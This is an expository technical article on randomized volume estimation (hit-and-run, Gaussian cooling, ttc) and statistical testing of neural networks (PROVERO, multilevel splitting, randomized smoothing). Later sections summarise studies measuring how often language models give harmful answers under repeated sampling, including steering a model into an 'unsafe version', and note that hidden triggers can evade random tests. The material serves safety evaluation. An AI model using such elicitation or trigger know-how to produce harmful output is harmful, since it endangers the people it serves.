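Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan found the first polynomial-time algorithm for estimating the volume of a convex body. It needs only a ball inside the body, a larger ball around it, and a membership test, which checks whether a given point is in the body. *Gaussian Cooling and O*(n^3) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume* (Cousins and Vempala, 2014) describes how the algorithm builds a chain of nested bodies from the inner ball up to the full body, estimates the ratio of each volume to the next by sampling, and multiplies the ratios. Multilevel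 splitting, a method for testing networks, uses the same kind of product.

Suppose we know the volume of the ball in 20 dimensions and want the volume of the cube around it. At each step, we enlarge the ball's radius by a factor of 2^(1/20), or about 3.5%, and keep only the part of the ball inside the cube. After 44 steps, the enlarged ball contains the whole cube, so the last body in the chain is the cube.

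Each body in the chain has at most twice the volume of the one before. Shrinking a body towards the centre by the same 3.5% factor exactly halves its volume, and the shrunken copy fits inside the previous body because the cube is convex. A random point from any body therefore lands in the previous one with probability at least 1/2, so the method estimates 44 large probabilities instead of one very small one. With 4,400 points per body, the standard deviation of the final estimate is at most about 10%. The total is about 194,000 points, compared with 4 billion for the simple method.

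The algorithm has to draw these points uniformly from the intersection of a ball with a cube or a more complicated polytope. There is no simple formula for doing this, so the algorithm uses a random walk.

### Hit-and-run

Hit-and-run, which Robert Smith introduced in 1984, is one of the standard walks. From the current point, it chooses a random direction, finds the two places where the line in that direction leaves the body, and jumps to a uniformly random point between them. For a polytope, each inequality limits how far the walk can go along the line, so a program can find both ends by checking each inequality once.

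In the small network with violation density 5/16, the failing part of the bottom triangle has corners (1/2, 0), (1, 0) and (3/4, 1/4). If the walk is at (0.75, 0.1) and draws the horizontal direction, the horizontal line through that point leaves the triangle at x1 = 0.6 and x1 = 0.9, and the next value of x1 is uniformly distributed between them.

The line through two points in the body is the same whichever point the walk starts from, so a jump from near the first to near the second is exactly as likely as the reverse. If the current point is uniformly distributed, the next one is too, and from other starting points the walk gradually approaches the uniform distribution.

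How quickly a random walk converges depends on bottlenecks in the body. If two 20-dimensional cubes of side 1 are joined by a corridor of width 0.1, the opening covers only 10⁻¹⁹ of a wall. A walk that starts in one cube will practically never reach the other, so its samples would miss half the volume. A convex body cannot have this shape, because it must contain every segment between its two large parts, and these segments fill in the space around the corridor.

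A convex body can still be long and thin, which slows the walk down. Programs therefore start by rounding the body, which means changing the coordinates so that its spread is similar in every direction, and later correct the volume for the change. Zhang (2026) proves in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* that hit-and-run needs about n² steps in a perfectly rounded n-dimensional body, ignoring logarithmic factors. This assumes a warm start, meaning that the starting point is at most M times as likely to fall in any part of the body as a uniformly random point would be.

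An earlier bound by Chen and Eldan also grows as n² but contains the factor (M/ε)¹¹, where ε is the permitted distance from the uniform distribution. For M = 2 and ε = 0.01, that factor is about 2 × 10²⁵. Zhang's bound replaces it with the cube of a logarithm, about 150 for the same values.

The older ball walk proposes a random point within a small fixed distance of the current one and stays where it is if the proposal falls outside the body. It can get stuck in corners. At the corner of a 20-dimensional cube, for example, only about one proposal in a million lands inside. Chen and Eldan note in *Hit-and-run mixing via localization schemes* (2022) that hit-and-run mixes rapidly from any interior point.

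### Gaussian cooling

The original algorithm by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan needed about n²³ membership tests, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For n = 20, that is about 8 × 10²⁹. By 2003, Lovász and Vempala had reduced this to about n⁴, partly by replacing the nested bodies with a sequence of increasingly flat probability distributions on the full body.

Cousins and Vempala reduced it to about n³ with Gaussian cooling. They use a density proportional to exp(−|x|²/(2σ²)) inside the body and zero outside, where |x| is the distance from the centre of the inner ball. The variance σ² starts at 1/(4n). In 20 dimensions this puts a typical point about half a unit from the centre, well inside a ball of radius 1, so the total mass of the first density is easy to calculate. The algorithm then raises σ² in stages until the density is nearly flat, and finishes with the uniform density. This density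 is 1 everywhere in the body, so its total mass is the volume.

At each stage, the algorithm draws points from the current density, computes the ratio of the next density to the current one at each point, and averages these values to estimate the ratio of the two total masses. Each point gives a number that is usually close to the average, whereas a point in the original chain could only be inside or outside the smaller body. In 20 dimensions, the standard deviation of these numbers is about 15% of their average during the early stages. The whole procedure therefore needs only about n random points, while the earlier algorithms with nested bodies needed at least n².

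The number of steps needed to sample a point also depends on σ². Until σ² reaches 1, Cousins and Vempala raise it by a factor of 1 + 1/n per stage, and each new point takes about n² steps of a ball walk. After that, a point takes about σ²·n² steps, but σ² can grow faster, by a factor of roughly 1 + σ²/n per stage, so doubling it takes about n/σ² stages. Multiplying the steps per point by the number of stages gives about n³ for every doubling, whatever the value of σ².

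The n³ bound holds only for well-rounded bodies, meaning those that contain a ball of radius 1 and whose points have an average squared distance from the centre of at most about n. Other bodies must first be rounded, and until recently the best method needed about n^3.5 tests to do this. *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (Liu, Stepin and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) reduces this to about n³ for every convex body. It also proves that no algorithm can round every convex body with substantially fewer tests. A faster volume algorithm would therefore have to avoid full rounding, and one may exist, since the known lower bound for computing volume is only about n².

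These figures are numbers of membership tests. For a polytope with about n inequalities, each test takes about n² multiplications, so the total is about n⁵ arithmetic operations.

### Why the algorithm has to be random

No deterministic algorithm with only a membership test can do as well, because the convex hull of a moderate number of points in a high-dimensional ball contains almost none of the ball's volume.

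The convex hull of m points, which is the smallest convex set containing them, fills at most m/2ⁿ of any n-dimensional ball that contains the points. For each point p, the smaller ball whose diameter is the segment from the centre c to p has at most 1/2ⁿ of the original ball's volume. These m smaller balls cover the hull. If a point x lies outside all of them, then the plane through x perpendicular to the line from c to x has all m points strictly on the same side as c, so x is not in the hull.

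Suppose a deterministic program tests a million points in 100 dimensions, and every answer is "yes" inside a certain ball and "no" outside it. The body could be the ball or the hull of the points that got a "yes", which has less than 10⁻²⁴ of the ball's volume. Both bodies give the same answers, so the program must return the same volume estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong by a factor of at least about 10¹² for one of them. Adding 200 more points to the hull guarantees that it contains a ball of reasonable size and hardly changes the result.

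In *Computing the Volume is Difficult*, Bárány and Füredi prove a stronger limit. For any polynomial-time deterministic algorithm, the ratio between its upper and lower bounds on the volume is at least (c·n/log n)ⁿ for some convex body in n dimensions, where c is a constant. This limit does not apply to randomized algorithms, because the body is fixed before the algorithm chooses its points, so an adversary cannot fit a convex hull to them.

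Bárány and Füredi's theorem applies only to algorithms that learn about the body through membership tests. A verifier also has the inequalities that define each polytope. Computing the exact volume from these is still #P-hard, but the theorem does not rule out a good deterministic approximation.

### Adding up overlapping pieces

If the polytopes that make up a failing region overlap, adding their volumes counts the overlaps more than once. *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (Shaw, Sarkar and Meel, 2025) gives the example of two squares of side 20, one with x and y between 20 and 40 and the other with x and y between 10 and 30. They overlap in a square of side 10, so the area of their union is 400 + 400 − 100 = 700.

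Correcting for every possible overlap soon becomes impossible, because forty polytopes have about a trillion combinations that might overlap. Richard Karp and Michael Luby showed in 1983 how to avoid this by sampling. Their method picks a piece with probability proportional to its size, draws a random point from it, and keeps the point only if no earlier piece on the list contains it. In the example, the method keeps every point from the first square and three quarters of those from the second, or 7/8 overall. Multiplying the sum of the two areas, 800, by 7/8 gives 700.

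Each point in the union has exactly one "first" piece, so no point is counted twice. With m pieces, the method keeps on average at least one in m of the points it samples, even if the union fills a tiny part of the surrounding space. But it may have to check each point against up to m pieces, and it needs the whole list of pieces from the start.

A newer method, by Meel, Vinodchandran and Chakraborty, processes the pieces one at a time and keeps a pool of random points. If it draws one point per unit of area, the first square contributes about 400 points. For the second square, the method deletes the roughly 100 points that lie in it, then adds about 400 new ones from the whole square. The pool then holds about 700 points, spread evenly over the union. If the pool becomes too full, the method deletes each point with probability 1/2 and halves the sampling rate. The estimated size is the final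 number of points divided by the final rate.

### ttc

Shaw and colleagues' program ttc applies this method to SMT formulas with linear inequalities over real variables. It replaces each inequality with a true-or-false variable and represents the formula as a circuit, which avoids the helper variables that a CNF translation would add. It then converts the circuit to DNF. The inequalities in each AND term define a polytope, and these polytopes may overlap.

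Older tools need disjoint pieces, which can far outnumber the original overlapping ones. Removing the overlap between two 20-dimensional cubes may require cutting the rest of one cube into 20 or more boxes, and each further cube can cut these boxes again. In one case, Shaw and colleagues found that 7 overlapping polytopes became 20,595 disjoint ones.

The proof for the pool method applies to finite sets, so ttc places a fine lattice over the space and treats a polytope's volume as a number of lattice points. It finds the largest ball that fits in each polytope and chooses a spacing small enough for the lattice count to match the volume closely. For the two squares with ε = 0.8, the paper's formula gives a spacing of 0.01, which puts about 4 million lattice points in each square, though ttc never lists them.

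For each polytope, ttc then:

1. estimates the volume with a practical version of Gaussian cooling;
2. deletes the pool's points that lie in this polytope;
3. chooses at random how many new points to draw, with an average equal to the estimated volume times the sampling rate;
4. halves the rate and thins out the pool if the new points would not fit;
5. draws the new points by hit-and-run and adds them to the pool.

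The pool's limit depends on the required accuracy, which is set by ε and δ. The theorem guarantees that the estimate is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the true volume with probability at least 1 − δ. For a few dozen polytopes and δ = 0.2, the limit is about 27,700 points with ε = 0.8 and about 1.7 million with ε = 0.1. For the two squares, ε = 0.8 allows any estimate from 140 to 1,260.

The printed algorithm handles small volumes badly because it starts at one point per unit of volume and can only lower that rate. For the failing region of the small network, which has area 5/16, it would draw 0.31 points on average and return zero about 73% of the time. The guarantee requires an answer between 0.0625 and 0.5625, but the algorithm can only return whole numbers here, so it would always be wrong. Starting at a higher rate or rescaling the coordinates would fix this. The program itself probably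 does something similar, because some of its benchmarks appear to have volumes far below 1. The problem matters for networks because analysts often scale inputs to lie between 0 and 1, which makes the failing volume at most 1.

### Results on synthetic polytopes

Shaw and colleagues tested ttc on 1,131 formulas with 6 to 34 dimensions and 6 to 42 polytopes, allowing an hour for each formula. ttc finished 1,112. The comparison tool, SharpSMT, finished 145 when it estimated the volumes of disjoint pieces and 142 when it computed them exactly. SharpSMT makes its estimates with PolyVest, which *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes* (2014) presents as the first practical tool for the task, able to handle single polytopes with dozens of dimensions. SharpSMT therefore probably finished fewer formulas mainly because of the number of pieces.

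The researchers generated all of the benchmarks as unions of cubes, simplices and zonotopes (shapes formed by adding line segments), so none came from a neural network. They had planned to use SMT-LIB, the standard collection of SMT formulas, but left it out because some of its regions are extremely thin. SharpSMT wrongly treated regions with a width of 10⁻⁷ as having no volume. Polytopes from networks may also be thin, for example where the boundaries of two units are almost parallel.

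The synthetic formulas also suit ttc unusually well because they are already lists of overlapping polytopes. Converting them to DNF never took more than 1.2 seconds, although this step can take exponential time in general. The experiments show that ttc handles a few dozen known polytopes well, but they don't show how it would perform on a formula whose polytopes are hard to list.

On the 142 formulas with known exact volumes, ttc's median relative error was 0.059 and its largest was 0.39, both well within the permitted 0.8. These formulas are probably among the easier ones, since an exact program could finish them. The other 970 or so that ttc solved have no known exact volumes to check against. With ε = 0.1, the largest error was above 0.1, which does not by itself contradict the theorem, since δ = 0.2 permits up to one answer in five to fall outside the range.

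### From the theorem to the program

ttc's theorem assumes accurate volumes and nearly uniform points from every polytope. Algorithms with proofs can supply both, but the number of steps in those proofs is far beyond any computer. Shaw and colleagues openly list the shortcuts they took.

| Task | Steps in the proofs | For n = 20 | What ttc does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the volume of one polytope | about 10¹⁶·n³ | 8 × 10¹⁹ | Stops when the estimate seems to have settled |
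| Draw one random point | about 10¹⁰·n² | 4 × 10¹² | Takes n steps, or 20 |

At a billion steps per second, estimating the volume of one 20-dimensional polytope would take about 2,500 years, and generating each random point would take more than an hour. The factor of 10¹⁶ comes from the ball walk in Cousins and Vempala's algorithm, where it makes the proof work. Nobody has shown that so many steps are necessary. The choice of n steps for hit-and-run is based on experiments by Lovász and Deák, who found that n steps gave practically independent points.

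Even 10¹⁰·n² steps would leave a gap in ttc's proof. The proof requires every lattice point to have nearly the same probability, but the known theorem for hit-and-run gives a much weaker guarantee, bounding only the total difference between the distribution of the walk's points and the uniform distribution. If that difference is 1%, the walk could still miss 1% of the polytope entirely. According to Zhang, newer walks have guarantees in Rényi-infinity divergence, which limits how far the probability of landing in any part of the body can exceed its value under the uniform distribution. This would close part of the gap, but the proof also needs a limit on how far the probability can fall below that value.

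The pool method guarantees a known error if the volumes and points it combines are accurate enough and the sampling rate starts high enough. But nobody has proved any values of ε and δ for the program as it runs, so its output is an estimate supported by experiments. This is weaker than a result from ApproxMC, whose solver gives exact answers and whose theorem covers the only random error.

A convergence test is also a weak safeguard, because a walk that has explored only part of a polytope can produce steady estimates of the wrong volume. *Volesti* (2020), which describes the package that ttc uses for volumes, acknowledges that an estimate's accuracy is unknown when the exact volume is unknown, and suggests statistical checks such as the effective sample size. These checks can detect a poor walk, but passing them does not prove that the walk sampled the polytope well. For failing regions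 with up to about 10 dimensions, a program could compute each polytope's volume exactly, and the sampling of random points would then be the only step without a proof.

### The number of pieces in a ReLU network

Random walks handle high-dimensional polytopes well, but they don't reduce the number of polytopes, and the running time also grows in proportion to that number. Even exact volumes for single polytopes would therefore not be enough for most networks. At one second per polytope, measuring every region that a single layer of 64 ReLU units can create would take up to 96 days with five inputs and about 5,800 years with ten.

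Allowing overlaps helps less here than it does for the synthetic formulas, because the regions for different patterns of on and off units meet only at their boundaries. Larger, overlapping polytopes appear only when the property fails regardless of whether some of the units are on or off. The strip where x1 ≥ 3/4 in the small network is such a polytope. Recognizing this requires arithmetic, but ttc's conversion to DNF uses only the logical structure and treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable. The conversion can therefore also list combinations of inequalities that no input satisfies. For a layer of 64 units with two inputs, nearly all of the 2⁶⁴ patterns are impossible.

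The helper variables in the usual translation of a network create another obstacle, because an equation fixes the value of each one. Adding the outputs of the small network's two hidden units as variables turns its failing region into a surface in four dimensions, which has zero volume. Shaw and colleagues leave formulas with such equations to future work. To use ttc now, an analyst would have to write every condition in terms of the inputs alone. In a deep network, that requires a separate linear expression for each activation pattern of the earlier layers. Running the network on a random input avoids this, because one run shows whether that input fails, however many pieces there are.

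## Testing a network at random inputs

The simplest way to estimate a violation density is to draw random inputs, run the network on each one and report the share that violate the property. This method is black-box, meaning that it uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works for any architecture.

### How many runs are enough

Each run behaves like the toss of a coin that lands on "fail" with probability p, the violation density. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share of failures can stray from p. After N independent runs, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives:

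N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an additive error of 0.01 with 99% confidence, N is about 26,500. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or units, so 26,500 runs are enough for both the small two-input network and an image classifier with millions of units. The ball in the 20-dimensional cube needed billions of points only because the goal there was a small relative error.

Researchers still use plain sampling. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian noise to the inputs of small networks trained on medical records and handwritten digits. They report the 95th percentile of each network's mean squared error.

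Ruling out rarer failures takes many more tests. If the failure density is at least one in a million, the same coin-toss reasoning shows that N random tests all pass with probability at most (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N. This bound falls to 1% at about 4.6 million tests, so it takes that many tests without a failure to claim with 99% confidence that the density is below one in a million.

| Claim, with 99% confidence | Runs needed |
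|---|---|
| The density is within 0.01 of the observed share | 26,500 |
| The density is within 0.001 of the observed share | 2.65 million |
| The density is below 0.01, after no failures | 459 |
| The density is below 10⁻⁶, after no failures | 4.6 million |
| The density is below 10⁻⁶, after one failure | 6.6 million |
| A density near 10⁻⁶ is within 10% of the observed share | about 660 million |

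Additive estimates take little computation, which is consistent with the proof that relative estimates are hard. If a CNF formula with 100 variables has exactly one model, its translation into a binarized network fails on one input in 2¹⁰⁰. A relative estimate has to distinguish that network from one that never fails, which would take on the order of 10³⁰ random runs. An additive estimate with a tolerance of 0.01 can be zero for both networks.

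### Testing against a threshold

Often an engineer only needs to know whether the density is below some limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool for this. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. PROVERO must then, with probability at least 1 − δ, return "yes" if the density is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η. Either result is acceptable if the density is between θ and θ + η.

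The building block is a test that separates two densities, θ₁ and a larger θ₂. It runs the network

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

times and compares the share of failures with a cut-off between θ₁ and θ₂. A share below the cut-off is evidence that the density is not above θ₂, and a share above it is evidence that the density is not below θ₁. Widely separated densities need few runs. PROVERO therefore starts with easy tests and moves to harder ones only when it has to:

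1. It divides δ by the largest number of tests it might need, so that the total probability of error stays below δ.
2. It tests 0 against θ. A low share proves that the density is not above θ, and PROVERO answers "yes".
3. It tests θ + η against 1. A high share proves that the density is above θ + η, and PROVERO answers "no".
4. If neither test settles the matter, it halves both gaps by moving their outer ends towards the threshold, and tests again.
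5. It skips any gap that is no wider than η. When both gaps are that narrow, it tests θ against θ + η and gives the result as its answer.

With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first test above takes 37 runs and the final test would take about 7.5 million. For a true density of 0.3, Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO returns "no" after 4,246 runs. They compare this with 55 million runs for estimating the density first, which would take a graphics processor over 1,000 hours on a large image network. This comparison somewhat overstates PROVERO's advantage, because the 55 million comes from a loose bound. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with 9.2 million runs.

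### What PROVERO achieved

The researchers tested 33 networks that classify MNIST digits, with 3,010 to 88,500 hidden units each, and five that classify ImageNet photographs, with roughly 15 to 50 million hidden units each. NPAQ, the hashing tool for binarized networks, could not handle any of these 38 networks. PROVERO ran on 36,971 combinations of image and perturbation size, with a time limit of 10 minutes for MNIST and about 33 minutes for ImageNet. It returned a verdict in more than 95% of MNIST cases and more than 98% of ImageNet cases. With δ = 0.01 for each case, the guarantee would allow about 370 wrong verdicts.

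They also ran ERAN, a verifier that tries to prove that no input in the perturbation region fails. ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the MNIST networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the images once each pixel could change by more than 0.05. PROVERO agreed wherever ERAN proved robustness, but a "yes" from PROVERO is a weaker claim than a proof from ERAN because many inputs in the region may still fail.

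The adaptive search helps less than the reported speedup suggests. Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO needed 687 times fewer runs than direct estimation for MNIST with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001. The median was 83,121 runs, which is almost exactly what the algorithm uses when none of its early tests succeeds and it runs the whole sequence. Going straight to the final test with the full δ would have taken about 19,000. The early tests do save runs on fragile networks. With these settings, if a network fails on 30% of the region, the algorithm will almost always return "no" after 16 runs.

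A "yes" can also leave open the possibility that the density is above the threshold θ. When η is at least as large as θ, PROVERO skips every test below the threshold, so a "yes" can only come from the final test, which rules out only densities above θ + η. For the MNIST settings, that limit is 0.0011, eleven times the threshold. The same applies to the experiment with PixelDP, a network that adds random noise to its computation and whose decision is guaranteed not to change within a certain distance of each image. PROVERO answered "yes" at five times that distance, with θ and η both 0.01. Baluta and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1% of the inputs there are adversarial, but PROVERO's guarantee supports only an upper limit of 2%. Each test took 20,753 runs and about 25 minutes.

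### Multilevel splitting

PROVERO treats all safe runs alike, even those where the network came close to an error. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) use this closeness to estimate much smaller error densities. They define a score that is zero or more when the network errs and negative when it is right, with a score just below zero meaning that it nearly erred. For a classifier, the score can be the highest output for any wrong label minus the output for the right one.

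Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, raises the score in steps:

1. Draw a set of random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of the inputs reach, such as the top tenth.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and replace them with copies of the ones above it.
4. Move each copy by a random walk that follows the original input distribution but rejects any step that would take the score below the level.
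5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares from all the steps.

If a tenth of the inputs survive each step, six steps reach a density of 10⁻⁶. The volume algorithms use the same product for a chain of nested bodies, but here the score defines the bodies, and they need not be convex.

Suppose the small network fails only where f is at least 0.998, which is about 0.1% of the square. Of 1,000 random points, about 100 will have f above 0.817. Copying those points and moving them within that region gives 1,000 points there, of which about 100 have f above 0.980. One more round raises the level to 0.998, so the estimated probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

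Estimating a density of 10⁻⁶ with 1,000 points and 10 moves per point at each new level takes about 51,000 runs. If the moves made the points fully independent, the standard deviation of the estimate would be about 23% of the density. Plain sampling would need around 18 million runs to match that.

If the density is exactly zero, the level would keep approaching zero and the method would never stop. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report zero. Any failing input the method finds is a definite counterexample, but a report of zero is only statistical evidence. They report that splitting could replace formal verification on benchmark problems, and that it also accurately estimated violation densities for larger networks.

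### Why splitting has no finite-sample guarantee

Baluta and colleagues object that splitting does not let the user choose a confidence level for the answer. The reason is that its points move by a random walk, and after a limited number of moves they may not follow the right distribution. If every set of points does follow it, splitting is in theory unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true density. But an unbiased estimator can still be far off in every run. For example, an estimator that returns zero 999 times out of 1,000 and a thousand times the true value once is unbiased.

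The main danger is missing failures that the score does not rise gradually towards. Suppose the score rises gently towards a harmless peak on one side of the region and sharply inside a tiny pocket of failures on the other. After the first round, nearly all surviving points will be on the gentle slope, and the walk is unlikely to cross the low-scoring inputs between the slope and the pocket. Repeated estimates could then agree closely and all be wrong. A hidden trigger might create such a pocket if the score hardly changes until the whole trigger is present.

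Splitting takes only a moderate number of steps, even for a density of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Unless NP = RP, no method this fast can give a good relative estimate for every binarized network, so some failures of this kind are unavoidable.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one in which failures are more common, and weights each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. In the small network with failures above 0.998, a tester could draw points only from the strip where x1 is at least 0.9. Failures are ten times as common there, so each one counts as a tenth, and the estimate needs a tenth as many runs. But the tester would miss any failures outside the strip, so the new distribution has to give some probability to every input that might fail.

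Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it scales poorly to many dimensions. An input's weight is often a product of one ratio per dimension, so weights can vary enormously between inputs. Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise to 784 pixels and shifts the noise's mean by a tenth of a standard deviation in each pixel. If the shift is unrelated to the failures, the weights become so uneven that about 2,500 runs give only as much information as one ordinary run.

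Access to a network's internals can help a sampler choose better directions. According to *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the estimators of Tit and colleagues (2023) are more efficient than splitting because they use this access. These methods need fewer runs, but they no longer treat the network as a black box. Recent work on language models involves the same trade-off.

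### Rare outputs of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton posed the problem of estimating how often one particular token gets the highest score when the input is a random sequence of tokens. Later researchers took up the same problem. Wu and Hilton used tiny language models with one, two or four layers, and ran each on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to get reference values.

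"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches. Importance sampling searches for token sequences that make the model produce the target token. The other approach works with activations, the internal values a network computes from its input. The paper's best method of this kind, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, so n activations give n² artificial ones. On the two-layer language model, importance sampling had the lower average error.

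That ranking depended on a correction that used the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returns zero, which makes the original error measure infinite. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates to avoid this, but the adjustment is impossible in practice because it requires the probabilities being estimated. QLD avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they are not.

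Parulekar and Liu apply multilevel splitting to the activations instead. Their score is the target token's margin over the strongest alternative. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to observed activations and use its gradient to guide the random walk towards typical values. The rising levels push the walk towards the target. In tuning experiments, an ordinary random walk typically had about twice the error, even with twice as many steps.

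The tests covered target probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer language models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. QLD may therefore be the better choice for an auditor who worries more about missing a failure than about a false alarm, even though it is more biased. Results at the lowest probabilities are uncertain, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in the reference runs.

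Parulekar and Liu say their estimates do not certify anything. The fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail, and the sampler may reach activations that no text can produce. They also have no evidence about language models of modern size.

### Random answers to a fixed prompt

In these experiments, only the input was random. In ordinary use, a language model also chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

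Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure these probabilities with fewer answers. They create an unsafe version of the language model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. To keep the weights from varying too much, they also blend the unsafe version with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴.

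The method needs the language model's weights and a second language model to judge which answers are harmful. It also produces estimates that nobody has checked. For one request to the language model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹², but 10,000 ordinary answers without a harmful one support only an upper limit of about 5 × 10⁻⁴. The estimates also vary greatly with wording. The highest among 25 harmless-looking rewrites of the same request was 0.0015.

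An evaluation covers far fewer prompts than users will send, so it can miss dangerous prompts that are likely to appear in deployment. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, 1,000 independent prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in an evaluation to the larger number expected in deployment. The forecasts worked even for thresholds that no prompt in the evaluation had reached, while a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution gave severe underestimates.

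Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated sampling by using the probability of a fixed harmful text instead. Angell and colleagues replaced that probability with their own estimates, and used 30% of their rewritten requests to predict the worst risk in the other 70%. They split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could be in both groups, which probably made the prediction easier than it would be for new users.

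### Splitting with prompts alone

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a system that needs only prompts and responses, so it also works on commercial language models. Splitting requires inputs that a random walk can change gradually, and text doesn't allow that. RareTrap therefore moves a point in a 200-dimensional space and uses the token vectors of a second, usually small language model to turn each position into a 40-token prompt. The score is the length of the response or the amount of repetition in it.

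The first level of splitting takes 1,000 prompts and each further level takes 900. With the same source of prompts, the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from about 0.0013 to 1 across ten open-weight language models. It was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.00034 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. The Claude estimate took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with that many prompts would have found about one such response. Splitting has little advantage for probabilities near 0.01, since 2,800 ordinary prompts would already produce about 28 such responses.

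The prompts are nearly random strings of tokens, so these probabilities do not measure how often a model fails in everyday use. Changing the source of prompts can change the result by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron language model, the probability of an overlong response fell from 0.545 to 0.0093. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four settings, and RareTrap's average estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals. They make no claim about its accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

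### What random tests cannot rule out

A sampled density, like a count, depends on the assumed input distribution, and Wang and colleagues note that engineers rarely know the true distribution of perturbations. They propose reporting the lowest robustness over a set of plausible distributions. If the set includes every distribution, this becomes worst-case robustness, because some distribution produces only failing inputs if any exist. In practice, they train a flexible distribution to produce as many failures as possible. The resulting robustness figures are lower than under the usual uniform or Gaussian noise, but a better search might lower them further.

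Even with the right distribution, no number of black-box tests can prove that a continuous region contains no failures. Suppose a tester runs a network on a billion inputs, choosing each one based on all earlier results. Another network could give the same outputs on those inputs and still fail in a small ball around an untested input. The tester cannot tell from the results which of the two networks they have.

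A small failing region can still matter. A trigger that fixes 30 bits of an image has a density of about 10⁻⁹ under uniform sampling. A test of 4.6 million random images would have a 99.6% chance of missing it, and the tester's claim that the density is below 10⁻⁶ would be correct. But an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time. Ruling out such a region requires either analyzing the network's weights or changing the classifier, as in randomized smoothing, which replaces the network's answer with a majority vote over its answers on noisy copies of the input.

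## Turning a sampled probability into a guarantee against every small change

Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the majority vote. The classifier that answers this way is called the smoothed classifier. Randomized smoothing turns a sampled probability into a worst-case guarantee about the smoothed classifier, not about the network itself. A tiny ball of inputs that the network misclassifies cannot decide the vote, because the noisy copies are spread over a much wider area. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far an input can move before the result of the vote might change.

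The noise adds an independent Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ to each value in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. The smoothed classifier returns the class whose preimage (the set of inputs that get that class) has the largest probability under a Gaussian centred on the input. Running it is therefore a form of volume estimation, with a Gaussian in place of the uniform distribution.

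### The theorem

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. If p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every input within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. Distance is straight-line (ℓ2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For p = 0.9, R is 1.28σ, so the smoothed classifier's decision is the same for every input within that distance, even though one noisy copy in ten gets a different class. The theorem holds for any network, and it still holds if p is replaced by a lower bound.

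If an attacker moves the input by a vector δ, the centre of the Gaussian moves with it, and the winning class loses some of its probability. The loss depends on the shape of that class's preimage, which is unknown, so the proof assumes the worst possible shape.

Moving the input by δ makes points ahead of it, in the direction of δ, more likely and points behind it less likely. The ratio of the new density to the old one depends only on how far ahead a point lies. Among all sets with probability p before the move, the one with the lowest probability afterwards consists of the points with the lowest ratios. These points form a half-space behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

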